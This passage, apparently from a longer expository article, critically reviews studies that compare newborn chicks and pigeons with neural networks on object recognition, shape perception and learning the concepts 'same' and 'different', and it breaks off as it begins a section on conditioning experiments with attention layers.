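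A still smaller network, with four layers, gives cleaner evidence. It scored 52.5% with random weights, close to guessing, and 77.2% after training. It learned from consecutive frames instead of altered copies of one image. Its loss pulls together the representations of three consecutive frames, about 0.3 seconds of experience, and pushes those of other frames away. Vision transformers trained in the same way also improved a great deal and matched or exceeded the chicks. Their success is stronger evidence against Wood's original conclusion, because a transformer has much less knowledge of space built into its design than a convolutional network.

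The 10-layer SimCLR network improved with more images up to about 20,000, while the autoencoder gained nothing from larger collections. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick takes in ten images a second, or about three million in its first week if it sleeps half the time. At that rate, the largest collection, 80,000 images, amounts to about four hours of a chick's life. But training went through the images 100 times, so the largest runs involved eight million presentations, and it isn't obvious that the networks learned from less than the chicks did.

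### The labels that chicks never had

Nobody told the chicks which object was which, whereas the probe was given the correct labels for thousands of images from 11 viewpoint ranges. Pandey and colleagues tried to address this objection in two ways. First, they trained the probe on one viewpoint range and tested it on the other 11. The scores fell but stayed well above 50%. The probe needs labels for fewer views in this test, but it still learns from labels how to tell the two objects apart.

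Their second test used no labels. They attached a decoder to each frozen network and trained it to rebuild the images from the rearing phase, which showed only the chick's own object. If the network "recognises" that object, the decoder should make smaller errors when rebuilding new views of it than when rebuilding the unfamiliar one. The decoder did so for the time-trained convolutional network and three of the four transformers, but not reliably for the largest transformer (p = 0.15). The differences were small. With roughly 2,400 images of each object, the strongest result corresponds to a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation, so in a random pair of images the familiar object would have the lower error only about 57% of the time. A chick that watches for 20 minutes could average over many images, so even a weak signal might be useful to it, but 57% is far below 88.9%.

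A further experiment makes the labels look even more important. The researchers trained the same kinds of network on video from head-mounted cameras worn by people during ordinary activities. Without any video from the box, these networks did about as well on the chicks' test as networks raised in it. Some methods did better with the human video and others with the box. A chick passes the test by recognising the object it grew up with. A network trained without either object can't do this, so a high score from a labelled probe must instead measure how well the network's representation separates any two such objects across changes of view.

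The probe's task also seems to have been easier than the chicks'. According to Pandey and colleagues, both objects turned through each of the 12 ranges, whereas the chicks always saw the unfamiliar object from the angle they knew best. If so, the networks did not face the misleading resemblance that made Wood's test hard.

The chicks and the networks can also be compared by which views they find difficult. The pattern of difficulty was very similar from chick to chick, and nearly all of the time-trained networks matched the chicks' average pattern as well as a typical chick did. This is better evidence of similarity than an overall score, but it rests on 12 viewpoint ranges from one experiment, and some views may be hard for any learner. Pandey and colleagues say they don't know how far the networks and the chicks use the same procedure.

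They withdraw Wood's 2013 conclusion and now credit the newborn brain with only a general ability to learn from the order in which things happen. The withdrawal is justified, because the images from the box evidently contain enough information to learn useful features from. But these experiments don't establish that chicks acquire the skill this way.

### From colour to shape

In another of Wood's experiments, chicks grew up with a two-sided object that had a different colour and shape on each side. The chicks could later tell a purple circle backed by a yellow triangle from a purple triangle backed by a yellow circle. *Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025) trained transformers of four sizes in a virtual copy of the chicks' box to test whether they would learn to group new objects by shape or by colour.

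This time they used no labelled probe. They showed each frozen network 16 objects, which combined four shapes with four colours, and compared the resulting representations u and v in pairs:

similarity(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / ( √(Σ uᵢ²) · √(Σ vᵢ²) )

The value is 1 if the two patterns of activity have the same proportions and near 0 if they are unrelated. A network's shape score is the average similarity of objects that match in shape, and its colour score is the average for objects that match in colour. A six-layer transformer with random weights had a shape score of 0.07 and a colour score of 0.90. After training on 80,000 images from the box, its shape score was 0.84 and its colour score was 0.06.

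The researchers then ablated the agent's experience in several ways, much as language researchers remove certain sentences from a model's training text. They shuffled the order of the images, kept the agent's head still, or made it jump between 49 spots instead of walking. In one further condition it could jump only nearer and farther, and in another only left and right. Each cell below gives the shape score and then the colour score, averaged over three seeds for the transformers.

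| Experience | Transformer, 3 layers | Transformer, 6 layers | Transformer, 9 layers | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exploration | 0.62 / 0.12 | 0.84 / 0.06 | 0.82 / 0.03 | 0.97 / 0.03 |
| Shuffled order | 0.18 / 0.85 | 0.36 / 0.48 | 0.21 / 0.60 | 0.14 / 0.84 |
| No head movements | 0.55 / 0.18 | 0.27 / 0.23 | 0.19 / 0.21 | 0.96 / 0.03 |
| Jumps between 49 spots | 0.44 / 0.22 | 0.27 / 0.23 | 0.18 / 0.23 | 0.96 / 0.02 |
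| Jumps nearer and farther only | 0.46 / 0.23 | 0.23 / 0.19 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.94 / 0.03 |
| Jumps left and right only | 0.86 / 0.06 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.20 / 0.22 | 0.97 / 0.03 |

Without head movements or smooth walking, the two larger transformers lose most of their reliance on colour but don't acquire a preference for shape. The last two rows add little, because the agent was already jumping instead of walking. The larger transformers score about the same with seven spots as with 49, so there is no sign that movement in a particular direction matters.

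These networks learn by making the representations of neighbouring frames agree. Shuffling keeps all the images but makes neighbouring frames unrelated, so the loss now trains the network to represent unrelated images similarly. The result shows that this training method depends on the order of events, as it must, but it can't show that every learner does.

The three-layer transformer doesn't fit the pattern. Its score fell little when its head was still, and it was higher with left-and-right jumps than with full exploration. Pandey and colleagues suspected a fluke, so they trained ten more networks of this size with full exploration and ten more with left-and-right jumps. Nine learned to group by shape after full exploration, and four did after left-and-right jumps. The order in the table was therefore misleading, and three seeds were too few. The new result is suggestive but not conclusive,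 because a gap at least this large would turn up in about 6% of such comparisons even if the conditions made no difference.

The convolutional networks used the same time-based loss and learned to group by shape in every condition except the shuffled one. A likely explanation is that head movements and walking show a transformer the same object in different parts of the image, so it can learn that position doesn't matter, while a convolutional network has much of this built in. The amount of experience a learner needs therefore depends on its architecture, and we can't infer what a chick needs from the transformer results unless chicks learn like transformers.

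The ablations also make a known weakness of the digital twin more serious. The virtual agent follows a route that a programmer wrote. It looks straight at the object while it walks, turns its head on a schedule and never sees its own wings or feet. If small changes in these movements decide whether a six-layer transformer groups objects by shape, then how real chicks move matters a great deal, and none of these networks received a real chick's views. Pandey and colleagues had already suggested in 2024 that researchers could link the virtual camera to the movements of a chick's head.

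The chicks and the networks were also tested on different tasks. Wood's chicks told apart two objects that each had a circle and a triangle, one shape purple and the other yellow. A chick that attended only to shape would have failed, since it had to remember which colour went with which shape. The networks got credit for grouping objects by shape instead of colour, so a network with a colour score near zero might do badly on the chicks' task.

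### How the networks learn to ignore colour

In *Solving the origins of knowledge*, a 2025 essay published by the International Congress of Infant Studies, Justin Wood describes the lab's networks as "generic (blank slate)" models without innate knowledge. The shape study fits that description least well, because the program altered the agent's views during training. It blurred some images, cropped all of them, flipped half from left to right, turned a fifth grey and randomly changed the colours of four fifths.

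Pandey and colleagues tested these alterations one at a time on networks that learned from human head-camera video. With no alterations, the six-layer transformer stayed colour-based (shape 0.05, colour 0.92). Blurring, cropping and flipping made no useful difference. Turning some images grey raised the shape score to 0.79, and changing the colours raised it to 0.81.

The loss rises when neighbouring frames have different representations, so if a program keeps changing the colours, a representation based on colour raises the loss. The training therefore penalises reliance on colour, much as Geirhos and colleagues' repainted photographs made texture useless. The researchers built into the training procedure their own belief that an object stays the same when its colour changes, which no chick could have learned from an object whose colours never changed.

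The same tests weaken another of the paper's conclusions, that small networks can't learn to group by shape. The one-layer transformer failed with all five alterations (shape 0.14, colour 0.81) but succeeded with colour changes alone (shape 0.84, colour 0.15), so its failure was apparently due to the combination of alterations and not just its size.

Pandey and colleagues propose that eyes naturally have the same effect as the alterations. Most light receptors in the human retina are rods, which don't register colour, and the colour-sensitive cones are packed most densely at the centre. So the researchers replaced the alterations with a simple artificial retina that kept colour inside a small central disc and turned everything else grey. With a disc of radius 7.5 pixels in a 320 × 320 image, the six-layer transformer grouped by shape (0.61 for shape against 0.35 for colour). With a radius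 of 15 it grouped by colour (0.26 against 0.72), and with 30 it did so almost entirely.

The smaller disc covers less than 0.2% of the picture, or about seven pixels after the program shrinks the image for the network. A retina with no colour worked slightly better for this network (0.72 against 0.23), so the benefit evidently came from the near absence of colour and not from the particular arrangement of rods and cones. A more realistic retina, with a blurred periphery and a centre that moves towards whatever is moving, produced a clear preference for shape on pictures of realistic objects (0.60 against 0.18). On the shapes from the chick experiment, the two scores tied at 0.44. Both retinas imitate a human eye, so they can explain the chicks' abilities only if a chick's eye also removes most of the colour.

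### Agents that have to choose for themselves

Wood's lab gave networks control of a virtual chick's body to test whether they use the information that a probe can find in them. Pak and colleagues call this a newborn embodied Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation passes for a person's. Researchers raise an agent in a copy of the chicks' box, and the agent passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the chicks.

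The 312 agents used a small convolutional network for vision and learned by reinforcement, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. Their only reward was an internal one for encountering something new, with none for approaching the object. All of the chicks imprinted, compared with 37% of the agents. In the recognition test, 5% of the agents preferred their own object across new views, compared with 87% of the chicks, and 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, which looked more like what they had seen in training. But a reward for novelty gives an agent little reason to stay near a familiar object, so an agent might have recognised its object and had no interest in it.

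In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) removed that problem by rewarding agents in proportion to how much of their view the object filled. They also used a harder task. In the original experiment, chicks spent five days with one object turning in front of one background picture, then recognised it in front of other backgrounds and from other angles. Because the object and background always appeared together during those five days, nothing the chicks saw then forced them to treat the object as separate from the background.

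Nearly all the agents learned to approach their object, so they had imprinted in the relevant sense, but none recognised it as the chicks did. When both objects appeared on the same kind of background, whether familiar or new, the basic agents performed at chance. Larger networks, a memory, and ten times as much training didn't fix this. Neither did a camera that registers only changes in brightness, which should have made the moving object stand out.

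The most informative failure involved agents that used ready-made vision networks, including DINOv2 and Segment Anything, which was built to outline objects. Parts of these networks did separate the object from its background, yet the agents still failed. Garimella and colleagues suspect that the agents had useful features available but couldn't discover which ones to use. A labelled probe selects those features for the network, so the high scores in the digital-twin studies are compatible with the agents' failures. So far, the claim that "generic learning suffices" applies only to features, not to a chick's whole behaviour. The agents date from 2023 and 2024 and come from a limited range of designs, so their failures don't show that no learning program could pass.

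### Chicks raised on line drawings

If networks learn as chicks do, they should also fail where chicks fail. Wood and Wood (2024) report one such failure in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*. They repeated the 2013 experiment with line drawings, which show an object's outlines but no surface colour, texture or shading. All 11 chicks raised with ordinary objects recognised them across the 12 viewpoint ranges. Only four of the 12 chicks raised and tested with line drawings did better than chance, and as a group they were not reliably above it.

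A second experiment, in which the objects turned through a full circle, gave similar results. All ten chicks succeeded with surfaces, compared with one of ten with line drawings. However, the chicks in both experiments had imprinted less strongly on the line drawings, which could by itself explain why they chose them less often. A third experiment used flat red shapes, either filled in or outlined, and the two groups imprinted about equally. Eight of 12 chicks recognised the filled shapes, compared with one of ten for the outlines.

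The third experiment makes weak attachment an unlikely explanation, but some doubts remain. The data for ordinary objects came from earlier studies, so the two groups of chicks were not raised in the same experiment. A chick that shows no preference may also see the difference between two drawings but regard them as the same sort of thing.

*Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* reports a digital twin of this work. Like the chicks, vision transformers with the time-based loss learned to recognise ordinary objects but not line drawings. Convolutional networks with the same loss learned from both. This is the best evidence in the series for preferring transformers as models of a chick, because only the transformers matched the chicks' behaviour. It also counts against using the convolutional networks' high scores as evidence of how chicks learn.

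### Objects that jump while out of sight

A learner that only adapts to its experience should learn a false rule about the world as readily as a true one if both are equally predictable. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction using object permanence, the expectation that a hidden object continues to exist where it went out of sight.

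In their first experiment, eight chicks spent four days with a virtual object that was never hidden. Then two screens rose from the virtual floor and the object moved behind one of them. In the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen. In a harder version, a screen moved to the middle, covered the object and carried it back to the side. Seven of the eight went to the correct screen, so most of them weren't just going to where they had last seen the object.

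The second experiment gave some chicks evidence against the expectation. Four chicks grew up in a world where an object that went behind a screen always came out from behind the same screen, and four grew up in an unnatural world where it always came out from behind the other one. Each chick saw thousands of these events without exception. In the test, the screens stayed up so that the chicks got no further information. All eight spent more time near the screen where the object had disappeared. If the chicks from the unnatural world had learned its rule and acted on it, they should have gone to the opposite screen.

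The experiment had only four chicks per world, though each completed many trials and they all behaved alike. The interpretation is less certain than the result. The experiment used only the easier kind of hiding, so a fixed habit of waiting where something vanished would explain the chicks' behavior without any belief about hidden objects. The chicks might also have learned the unnatural rule but still followed that habit.

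On either reading, the behaviour did not come from what the chicks had seen since hatching. Wood and colleagues call it an inductive bias and suggest that it could come from waves of spontaneous activity that sweep across the retina before birth or hatching. These waves hold together and move along continuous paths, as objects do, so a brain could learn from them to expect continuity. A critical period, after which some brain circuits stop changing, might then protect that expectation from later evidence. The bias has limits, though. Chicks raised with objects whose visible movements are jerky become worse at tracking hidden ones.

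If chicks learn from retinal waves while still in the egg, Wood could keep the view that brains begin as general learners. But then the chicks and the networks did not have the same experience. The chicks' visual systems had been active before they hatched, while the networks started from random weights and began training with the first image from the box. Pandey and colleagues suggested in 2024 that future studies could train networks on simulated retinal waves first.

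## Learning the concepts "same" and "different"

A chick recognises its object by comparing what it sees with something it remembers. Judging whether two unfamiliar objects match is a stricter test of abstraction, because no feature of either object gives the answer. Two blue triangles count as "same", and so do two red circles, although the pairs have no colour or shape in common. In Quanta Magazine's *Same or Different?*, the machine-learning researcher Matthew Ricci calls this the simplest question about an image that has nothing to do with the image's features.

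Some algebra makes the point exact. Suppose a learner sees two pictures side by side, each of them either A or B. It gives u points to the picture on the left and v points to the one on the right, and answers "same" if the total exceeds t. To be right about the pairs AA and BB it needs

u(A) + v(A) > t and u(B) + v(B) > t

and to be right about AB and BA it needs

u(A) + v(B) < t and u(B) + v(A) < t

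The first line adds up to more than 2t and the second to less than 2t, but both contain the same four numbers, so their sums must be equal. No choice of points satisfies both lines, so a learner that scores each picture separately must fail.

An animal trained with eight pictures could still succeed by memorising all 64 possible pairs. Psychologists therefore test whether it can apply the concept to new pictures, which should not resemble the old ones. They also avoid repeating test pictures, because an animal can learn the answers during the test. Some say the animal should also do as well with new pictures as with familiar ones. If it scores 90% on familiar pairs and 70% on new ones, it may be using the concept some of the time, or it may only be responding to resemblances between the new pictures and the old ones.

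### Three tasks for animals

*Learning same and different relations* (Gentner, Shao and colleagues, 2021) reviews three tasks that the psychologist David Premack distinguished. The tasks sound similar but differ greatly in difficulty.

| Task | What the animal sees | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Match-to-sample | A, then a choice of A or B | A |
| Same/different | AA or AB | One response for AA, another for AB |
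| Relational match-to-sample | AA, then a choice of XX or YZ | XX |
| Relational match-to-sample | BC, then a choice of XX or YZ | YZ |

Pigeons, macaques, honeybees and ten-month-old infants can all pass match-to-sample tests. Passing is weak evidence that they have a concept of "same", because an animal can choose whatever looks most like the sample. That strategy fails in the relational version, where an animal shown AA must choose XX over YZ, since XX looks no more like AA than YZ does.

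Premack's chimpanzee Sarah, who had learned to use plastic chips as symbols for "same", "different" and other words, got every relational trial right. Four chimpanzees without symbol training were still at chance after 15 sessions of 12 trials. In a later study, four symbol-trained chimpanzees, including Sarah, passed within 96 trials, while one without such training had not passed after 128. Premack took this to mean that symbols make abstract relations thinkable. But learning the chips also gave the animals practice at judging pairs, so either the symbols or the practice could explain their success.

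Some animals have passed in other ways. Six of 28 baboons reached 80% correct after 15,400 to 32,100 trials. Two crows and two parrots passed after long training on other matching tasks. Four-year-old children pass without practice, but three-year-olds fail unless someone first teaches them to label pairs "same" and "different".

### How many pictures a pigeon needs

Experiments that varied the number of training pictures suggest that pigeons can learn the two-picture version of the same/different task. For decades they seemed unable to, and Gentner and colleagues still list it as a task that pigeons fail.

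The researchers showed pigeons, rhesus monkeys and capuchin monkeys two pictures and a white rectangle. The animal had to touch or peck the lower picture if the two matched, and the rectangle if they differed. Training began with eight pictures. Once an animal had mastered them, the researchers tested whether its learning transferred to new pictures, then enlarged the training set in steps, to 128 pictures for the monkeys and 1,024 for the pigeons. Transfer improved as the set grew. Monkeys did as well with new pictures as with familiar ones by the time they had trained on 128 pictures, and pigeons did so by the time they had trained on 256.

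Pigeons trained on more pictures also got more training and more tests, either of which could have caused the improvement. To rule this out, the researchers kept some pigeons on the original eight pictures for just as long and tested them at the same points. These birds showed no transfer. If the researchers had stopped at eight pictures, they would have wrongly concluded that pigeons lack the concept.

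The procedure can matter as much as the number of pictures. In another experiment, pigeons learned match-to-sample with just three cartoons: an apple, a duck and some grapes. Each bird trained on six of the 12 possible displays. A bird that had learned "if the sample is a duck, choose the duck" should also get the other six right, while one that had memorised whole displays should not. Birds that pecked the sample once or not at all failed with the other six displays and with new cartoons, so they had evidently memorised displays. Birds that had to peck the sample 20 times before choosing did as well with new cartoons as with the training cartoons.

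### Variety instead of sameness

Pigeons learn much more easily from displays of 16 icons that are either all the same or all different. But such displays also differ in variety, which researchers measure as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the display that icon i takes up. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0 and sixteen different ones have an entropy of 4. An animal could learn to respond differently to uniform and varied displays without comparing any two icons.

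To separate the two accounts, researchers tested displays between all-same and all-different. If 15 icons match and one doesn't, the entropy is about 0.34. An animal that checks whether all the icons match should call this display different, while one that judges how varied the icons are should usually call it the same. The pigeons' "different" responses declined gradually as the displays became less varied. Two different icons have an entropy of 1, which is much closer to 0 (all icons the same) than to 4 (16 different icons). When shown only two icons, the pigeons either performed at chance or answered "same".

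Variety was therefore a shortcut in these experiments, and it can also mislead researchers who study people. Gentner and colleagues report that three-year-olds readily match large arrays by their variety but fail the relational task with pairs. Two-item displays are the better test, because judging whether two items are varied requires judging whether they differ.

### Where convolutional networks failed

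In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained nine convolutional networks on each of 23 visual problems, with a million training images per problem. Some problems depended on position, such as whether the largest of three shapes lay between the other two. Others depended on whether shapes were identical, and the networks did worse on these. On the hardest identity problems, even the best network was not clearly above chance, whereas people in an earlier study had needed about six examples. *Differential Involvement of EEG Oscillatory Components* (2021) independently confirmed that convolutional networks learn spatial relations much more easily than sameness.

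The 23 problems used different pictures, which could have made some problems harder than others. Kim and colleagues removed this confound by labelling the same images in two ways. Each image contained two small squares of random black and white pixels on a blank background. One set of networks was trained to classify the squares as side by side or one above the other, and another set was trained to classify them as identical or different.

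Every network learned the position task almost at once and reached nearly 100% accuracy. Whether a network learned the sameness task depended on the size of the image. When the image was more than 60 pixels wide, over half of the training runs stayed at chance accuracy through 20 million images. Larger networks were more accurate when they learned the task but failed to learn it more often.

Enlarging the squares from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 pixels raises the number of possible patterns from 512 to about 563 trillion but made no visible difference, so the networks can't have been memorising patterns. Kim and colleagues suggest that they learned subtraction templates, which are filters that add up the pixels in one region and subtract those in another, so that identical squares cancel out. But each template works for only one relative position of the squares, and doubling the width of the image roughly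 quadruples the number of relative positions.

If this is right, the task should become easy when position no longer matters. To test this, the researchers put each square in its own image and sent the two images through separate copies of a network before a final part compared the results. This "Siamese" network learned the task within five million images, whatever the image size. A relation network, which compares all pairs of locations in an image, does not separate the squares this way, since a location may contain half a square or none, and it struggled with large images too. In a simpler task with 12 coloured shapes, it reached about 90% accuracy on the 11 it had trained on but stayed at chance on the one left out.

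Kim and colleagues concluded that networks need some way to separate objects, which brains may do through attention, working memory and other feedback processes. Their Siamese network doesn't show that feedback is necessary, though, because the researchers separated the objects by hand and the network then succeeded without feedback.

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) note in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that other researchers cited such results to argue more broadly that networks without feedback can't learn sameness at all. That claim soon became doubtful when, according to Quanta Magazine, Funke and Borowski got above 90% on one of the original same-different problems by using a network with 50 layers instead of six.

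### Success on one kind of picture

A network that scores well on new squiggles might still have learned something specific to squiggles. Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers, cognitive scientists at the University of Bristol, tested for this in a 2022 study. They trained deep convolutional networks (CNNs) on some kinds of same-different image and tested them on others, such as arrows, polygons and coloured shapes. Drawing the outlines two pixels thick instead of one often reduced accuracy from nearly perfect to barely above chance. Puebla told Quanta Magazine that it was "very unlikely that CNNs are going to solve this problem" by themselves. Funke agreed that the networks had not learned the general concept but warned against concluding that such networks never could.

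Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, compared a convolutional network (ResNet-50) with a vision transformer, and varied the networks' earlier training and the kind of pictures they learned from. Each network started from random weights, from training on ImageNet, or from CLIP's training on captioned pictures. It then learned the same-different task from 6,400 images of one kind, and the researchers tested it with objects it had not seen.

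When trained from random weights, neither architecture did better than chance on squiggles. Starting from CLIP's pretrained weights, both scored above 97% on new objects of the kind they had trained on. The figures below show the transformer's accuracy on other kinds of pictures, in per cent. Each is the median of five runs.

| Trained on | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
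|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

The number of training objects was the same in every row, so the differences must come from the kind of object. Squiggles have no colour or surface pattern, which leaves only their outlines to compare. Coloured shapes allowed an easier solution, because any two "different" shapes in training differed in colour, texture and outline at once. Tartaglini and colleagues took the transformer trained on these shapes and tested it on pairs with matching colour and texture but different outlines. It classified 89% of them as "same". When they made the training shapes plain grey, the figure fell to 2%.

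The first network had still learned a relation, since it correctly compared two unfamiliar objects using the properties it had learned to compare, but it wasn't quite the relation the researchers meant. Transfer to new objects shows that a learner hasn't just memorised pairs, but it doesn't show which properties the learner compares.

The median in the table's top row hides the fact that one of the five runs did much worse on the other kinds of picture. Also, a network can score 50% even if it separates the "same" pairs from the "different" ones, because it may put the dividing line in the wrong place and give every pair the same answer. Tartaglini and colleagues found that this explained some of the failures but not all.

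Matching objects in these pictures were identical pixel by pixel, so a network could have compared small patches instead of whole objects. To rule this out, the researchers rendered scenes with two solid objects on a table, each turned at random, so that even matching objects had different pixels. Without any training on such scenes, the CLIP transformers had median scores between 80% and 90%. The CLIP version of ResNet-50 did not transfer consistently, so architecture evidently mattered too. It isn't clear which aspect of CLIP's training helped. It could be the number of pictures, their variety, or captions with phrases such as "two of".

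### Changing only the training rule

Convolutional networks without any earlier training remained the hard case. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, went back to the small networks that Kim and colleagues had used and changed only the way they learned. They used ten kinds of image, nine of them from Puebla and Bowers. Ordinary training looks for weights w that make the total loss small:

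minimise Σₜ Lₜ(w)

Here t stands for a kind of image. Meta-learning looks for weights that make the loss small after a little practice on that kind:

minimise Σₜ Lₜ(w − η · ∂Lₜ/∂w)

In each round, a copy of the network takes a learning step on four to ten labelled practice images and then classifies three others of the same kind. The program adjusts the original weights so that the copy would have done better on those three. A feature that works only on the practice images doesn't help with the other three, which may be why the method tends to produce a general solution.

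Both groups of networks saw the same images. With ordinary training, scores stayed near 50% for almost every kind of image, even though the networks had trained on all ten kinds. With meta-learning, the six-layer network was almost perfect, but the two-layer network still failed on most kinds, so depth mattered as well. The researchers then left each kind out of training in turn and tested the six-layer network on it. The network scored about 95% or better on seven of the ten kinds and lower on arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. It did worst on lines but still scored above chance, while Puebla and Bowers's much larger networks had been at chance on them.

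These results refute the claim that such networks can't represent a general same-different relation, but the comparison with earlier work is less fair than it looks. The test rounds seem to have had the same form as the training rounds. If so, the network could practise on a few labelled images of the new kind before answering, which Puebla and Bowers's networks could not. The ordinary networks also failed on the kinds of image they had trained on, so their low scores aren't evidence that such networks learn the task but fail to generalise. Kim and colleagues' networks had reached about 75% on one of these kinds with far more images.

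Researchers in this field have seen an architecture fail under one training regime and blamed the architecture. To support that conclusion, they would have needed to vary the training as widely as the architecture. Researchers made the same mistake with pigeons when they took a failure with eight pictures to be a limit of the species. Repeated failures can't prove that an architecture is unable to learn the concepts, because another training regime might work, and a single success would disprove the claim.

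The right architecture does not necessarily make the task easy. In *Learning Same-Different Relations of Visual Properties*, Kellman, Baker and colleagues (2025) tested a twin network, pretrained on ImageNet, that processes the two objects separately, as the Siamese network does. The network learned to compare objects by two properties, such as colour and texture, and was then tested on new colours, textures or shapes. Its best score was 62%, and its other scores were no higher than 55%. People scored about 80% after 256 training trials. They also learned better when shape was one of the relevant properties, whereas the network learned better when shape was irrelevant.

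### Why the form of the input matters

An older dispute did not involve images. In 1999 and 2001, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that standard neural networks can't learn a general rule of identity, and showed that several failed to do so. In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) attribute these failures to how the items were encoded as input.

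Marcus's networks had a separate input unit for each item or property. The unit for "duck" is 1 when a duck appears and 0 otherwise. The learning rule changes a weight in proportion to the input that passes through it, so training on other items, however long, never changes the weights from the duck unit. If no duck appears in training, those weights are still random when the network is first tested on a duck, and its answer is arbitrary.

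Geiger and colleagues instead gave each item a list of random numbers, so that every item used every input unit. A network with one layer of hidden units then learned to tell identical pairs from different ones. It was nearly perfect after a thousand or so examples, on items that had never occurred in training. They also showed that suitable weights exist. Two hidden units for each position i in the lists a and b are enough:

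max(0, aᵢ − bᵢ) + max(0, bᵢ − aᵢ) = |aᵢ − bᵢ|

The sum over all positions is zero only if the lists are identical. This method uses subtraction, as Kim and colleagues' templates do. But here the two items always arrive at the same input units, so one set of weights handles every pair, whereas an image network has to find the objects before it can compare them.

The relational task was to judge whether two pairs had the same relation. It was harder, and a network needed more than 20,000 examples to learn it. Geiger and colleagues then took a network that had learned only the simple task and applied it three times, once to each pair and once to the two results. It was above chance with no training on the relational task and nearly perfect within 2,000 examples. This supports the suspicion that practice, and not only symbols, helped the chimpanzees. But the researchers combined the three steps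 themselves, so the network didn't have to discover that the task has this structure. Before further training, the network was also much better at recognizing when the relations differed than when they matched.

### A memory that does the comparing

Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols Through Binding in External Memory*, built the comparison between images into the network's architecture. Their network stores each image's representation in one column of a memory and a label it generates, called a key, in another. When a new image arrives, the memory compares its representation with each stored one by taking their dot product. The part of the network that decides receives only the keys of the best matches and a measure of how good the matches are, not the images themselves.

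Webb and colleagues used 100 characters, varied how many appeared in training, and tested the networks on the rest. They also added a normalisation step, which takes each number in a representation, subtracts its average over the images in the problem, and divides by its spread. The table gives the same/different scores in per cent.

| Network | 50 training images | 15 | 5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
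| Memory network, normalised | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Transformer, normalised | 100 | 100 | 100 | 72.3 |
| Transformer, not normalised | 99.9 | 95.4 | 73.7 | 56.1 |
| Memory network, not normalised | 50.0 | 50.1 | 49.8 | 50.1 |

Like the pigeons, the transformer without normalisation transfers better the more images it has trained on. But training on more images also gave it more problems to learn from, 4,900 with 50 images compared with four with two, and there was no control like the pigeons that stayed with eight pictures.

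The memory network's perfect scores depend heavily on normalisation, which subtracts the average of the two images from each. If the images are identical, each equals the average, so every number becomes zero, whatever they show. If the images differ, the numbers that differ become roughly +1 for one image and −1 for the other. The memory's sum of products is then zero for every matching pair and clearly negative for the rest, so the network has little to learn except the threshold that separates the two cases. Without normalisation, it never learned the task, even when the test images were familiar, though Webb and colleagues did little to tune that version.

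They also normalised each pair separately in relational match-to-sample, where the memory network scored 95% after training on five images. So the best evidence that the memory helps comes from another task, in which the network saw a row of three images with a pattern such as ABA and had to complete a second row in the same pattern. Normalisation doesn't reveal the answer in this task. After training on five images, the memory network scored 95.2% without normalisation, while the transformer scored 67.1% even with it.

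### How vision transformers compare two objects

Transformers have no such memory for comparisons, so it is less obvious how the successful ones in Tartaglini and colleagues' study solved the task. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) looked inside vision transformers that scored at least 97% on same/different and relational tasks, using images of simple objects in 16 shapes and 16 colours. In the first half of the 12-layer CLIP transformer, each object's patches drew mostly on information from that object. Around the sixth layer, they began to draw on the other object instead.

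This sequence suggests that the network first identifies each object and then compares them, but a pattern of information flow doesn't prove it. The researchers therefore used a form of causal abstraction, which tests a proposed procedure by intervening on a network's internal activity. They replaced the activity that encoded one object's colour with activity for another colour. When the objects had differed only in colour and the swap made them match, the network's answer tended to change to "same". Swapping shape worked the same way. The swaps succeeded in the early layers and failed from the fifth layer on, as expected if the comparison has begun by then.

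They also tested how general the comparison was by inserting activity into the network that matched no real colour or shape. The comparison worked well for sums of two familiar patterns, less well for blends of them, and not at all for random numbers. The network's concept of sameness therefore went beyond memorised objects but didn't extend to arbitrary inputs.

In the relational task, a linear probe could detect from the fifth layer onwards whether a pair was "same" or "different". Adding the probe's "different" pattern to a matching pair made the network treat the pair as mismatched, whatever its shapes and colours. Adding the "same" pattern to a pair that already matched had little effect, so disturbing the network was not enough by itself to change its answer. The intervention worked reliably only at the fifth layer. In later layers it no longer changed the answer, even though the probe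 was just as accurate.

The researchers could also repair networks that had failed. A transformer trained from random weights scored 76.5% on the same/different task and 50.1% on the relational one. They added one loss that rewarded separate representations of colour and shape, and another that rewarded attending first within objects and then between them. Either loss alone raised the same/different score to about 94%. The relational task needed both losses to reach 94.1%, and its score was only 77.4% for combinations of shape and colour that had not occurred in training.

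## Conditioning experiments on attention layers

The transformers that learned to compare two objects did so through attention, an operation that lets one part of an input draw on information from another. Attention also acts as a short-term memory, letting a language model at the end of a paragraph use what came at the beginning. Engineers have built several versions of attention that store information differently. Theories of animal learning differ in similar ways, and the experiments psychologists have long used to study those differences can also be run on attention layers.

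### Why some rats did not learn to fear a light

In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another. For example, a dog learns to salivate at the sound of a metronome that has regularly preceded food. The psychologist Leon Kamin described an experiment with rats that conflicts with the simplest explanation of this learning, which is that the animal links any two events that occur together. The experiment appears in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, his paper for a 1967 symposium.

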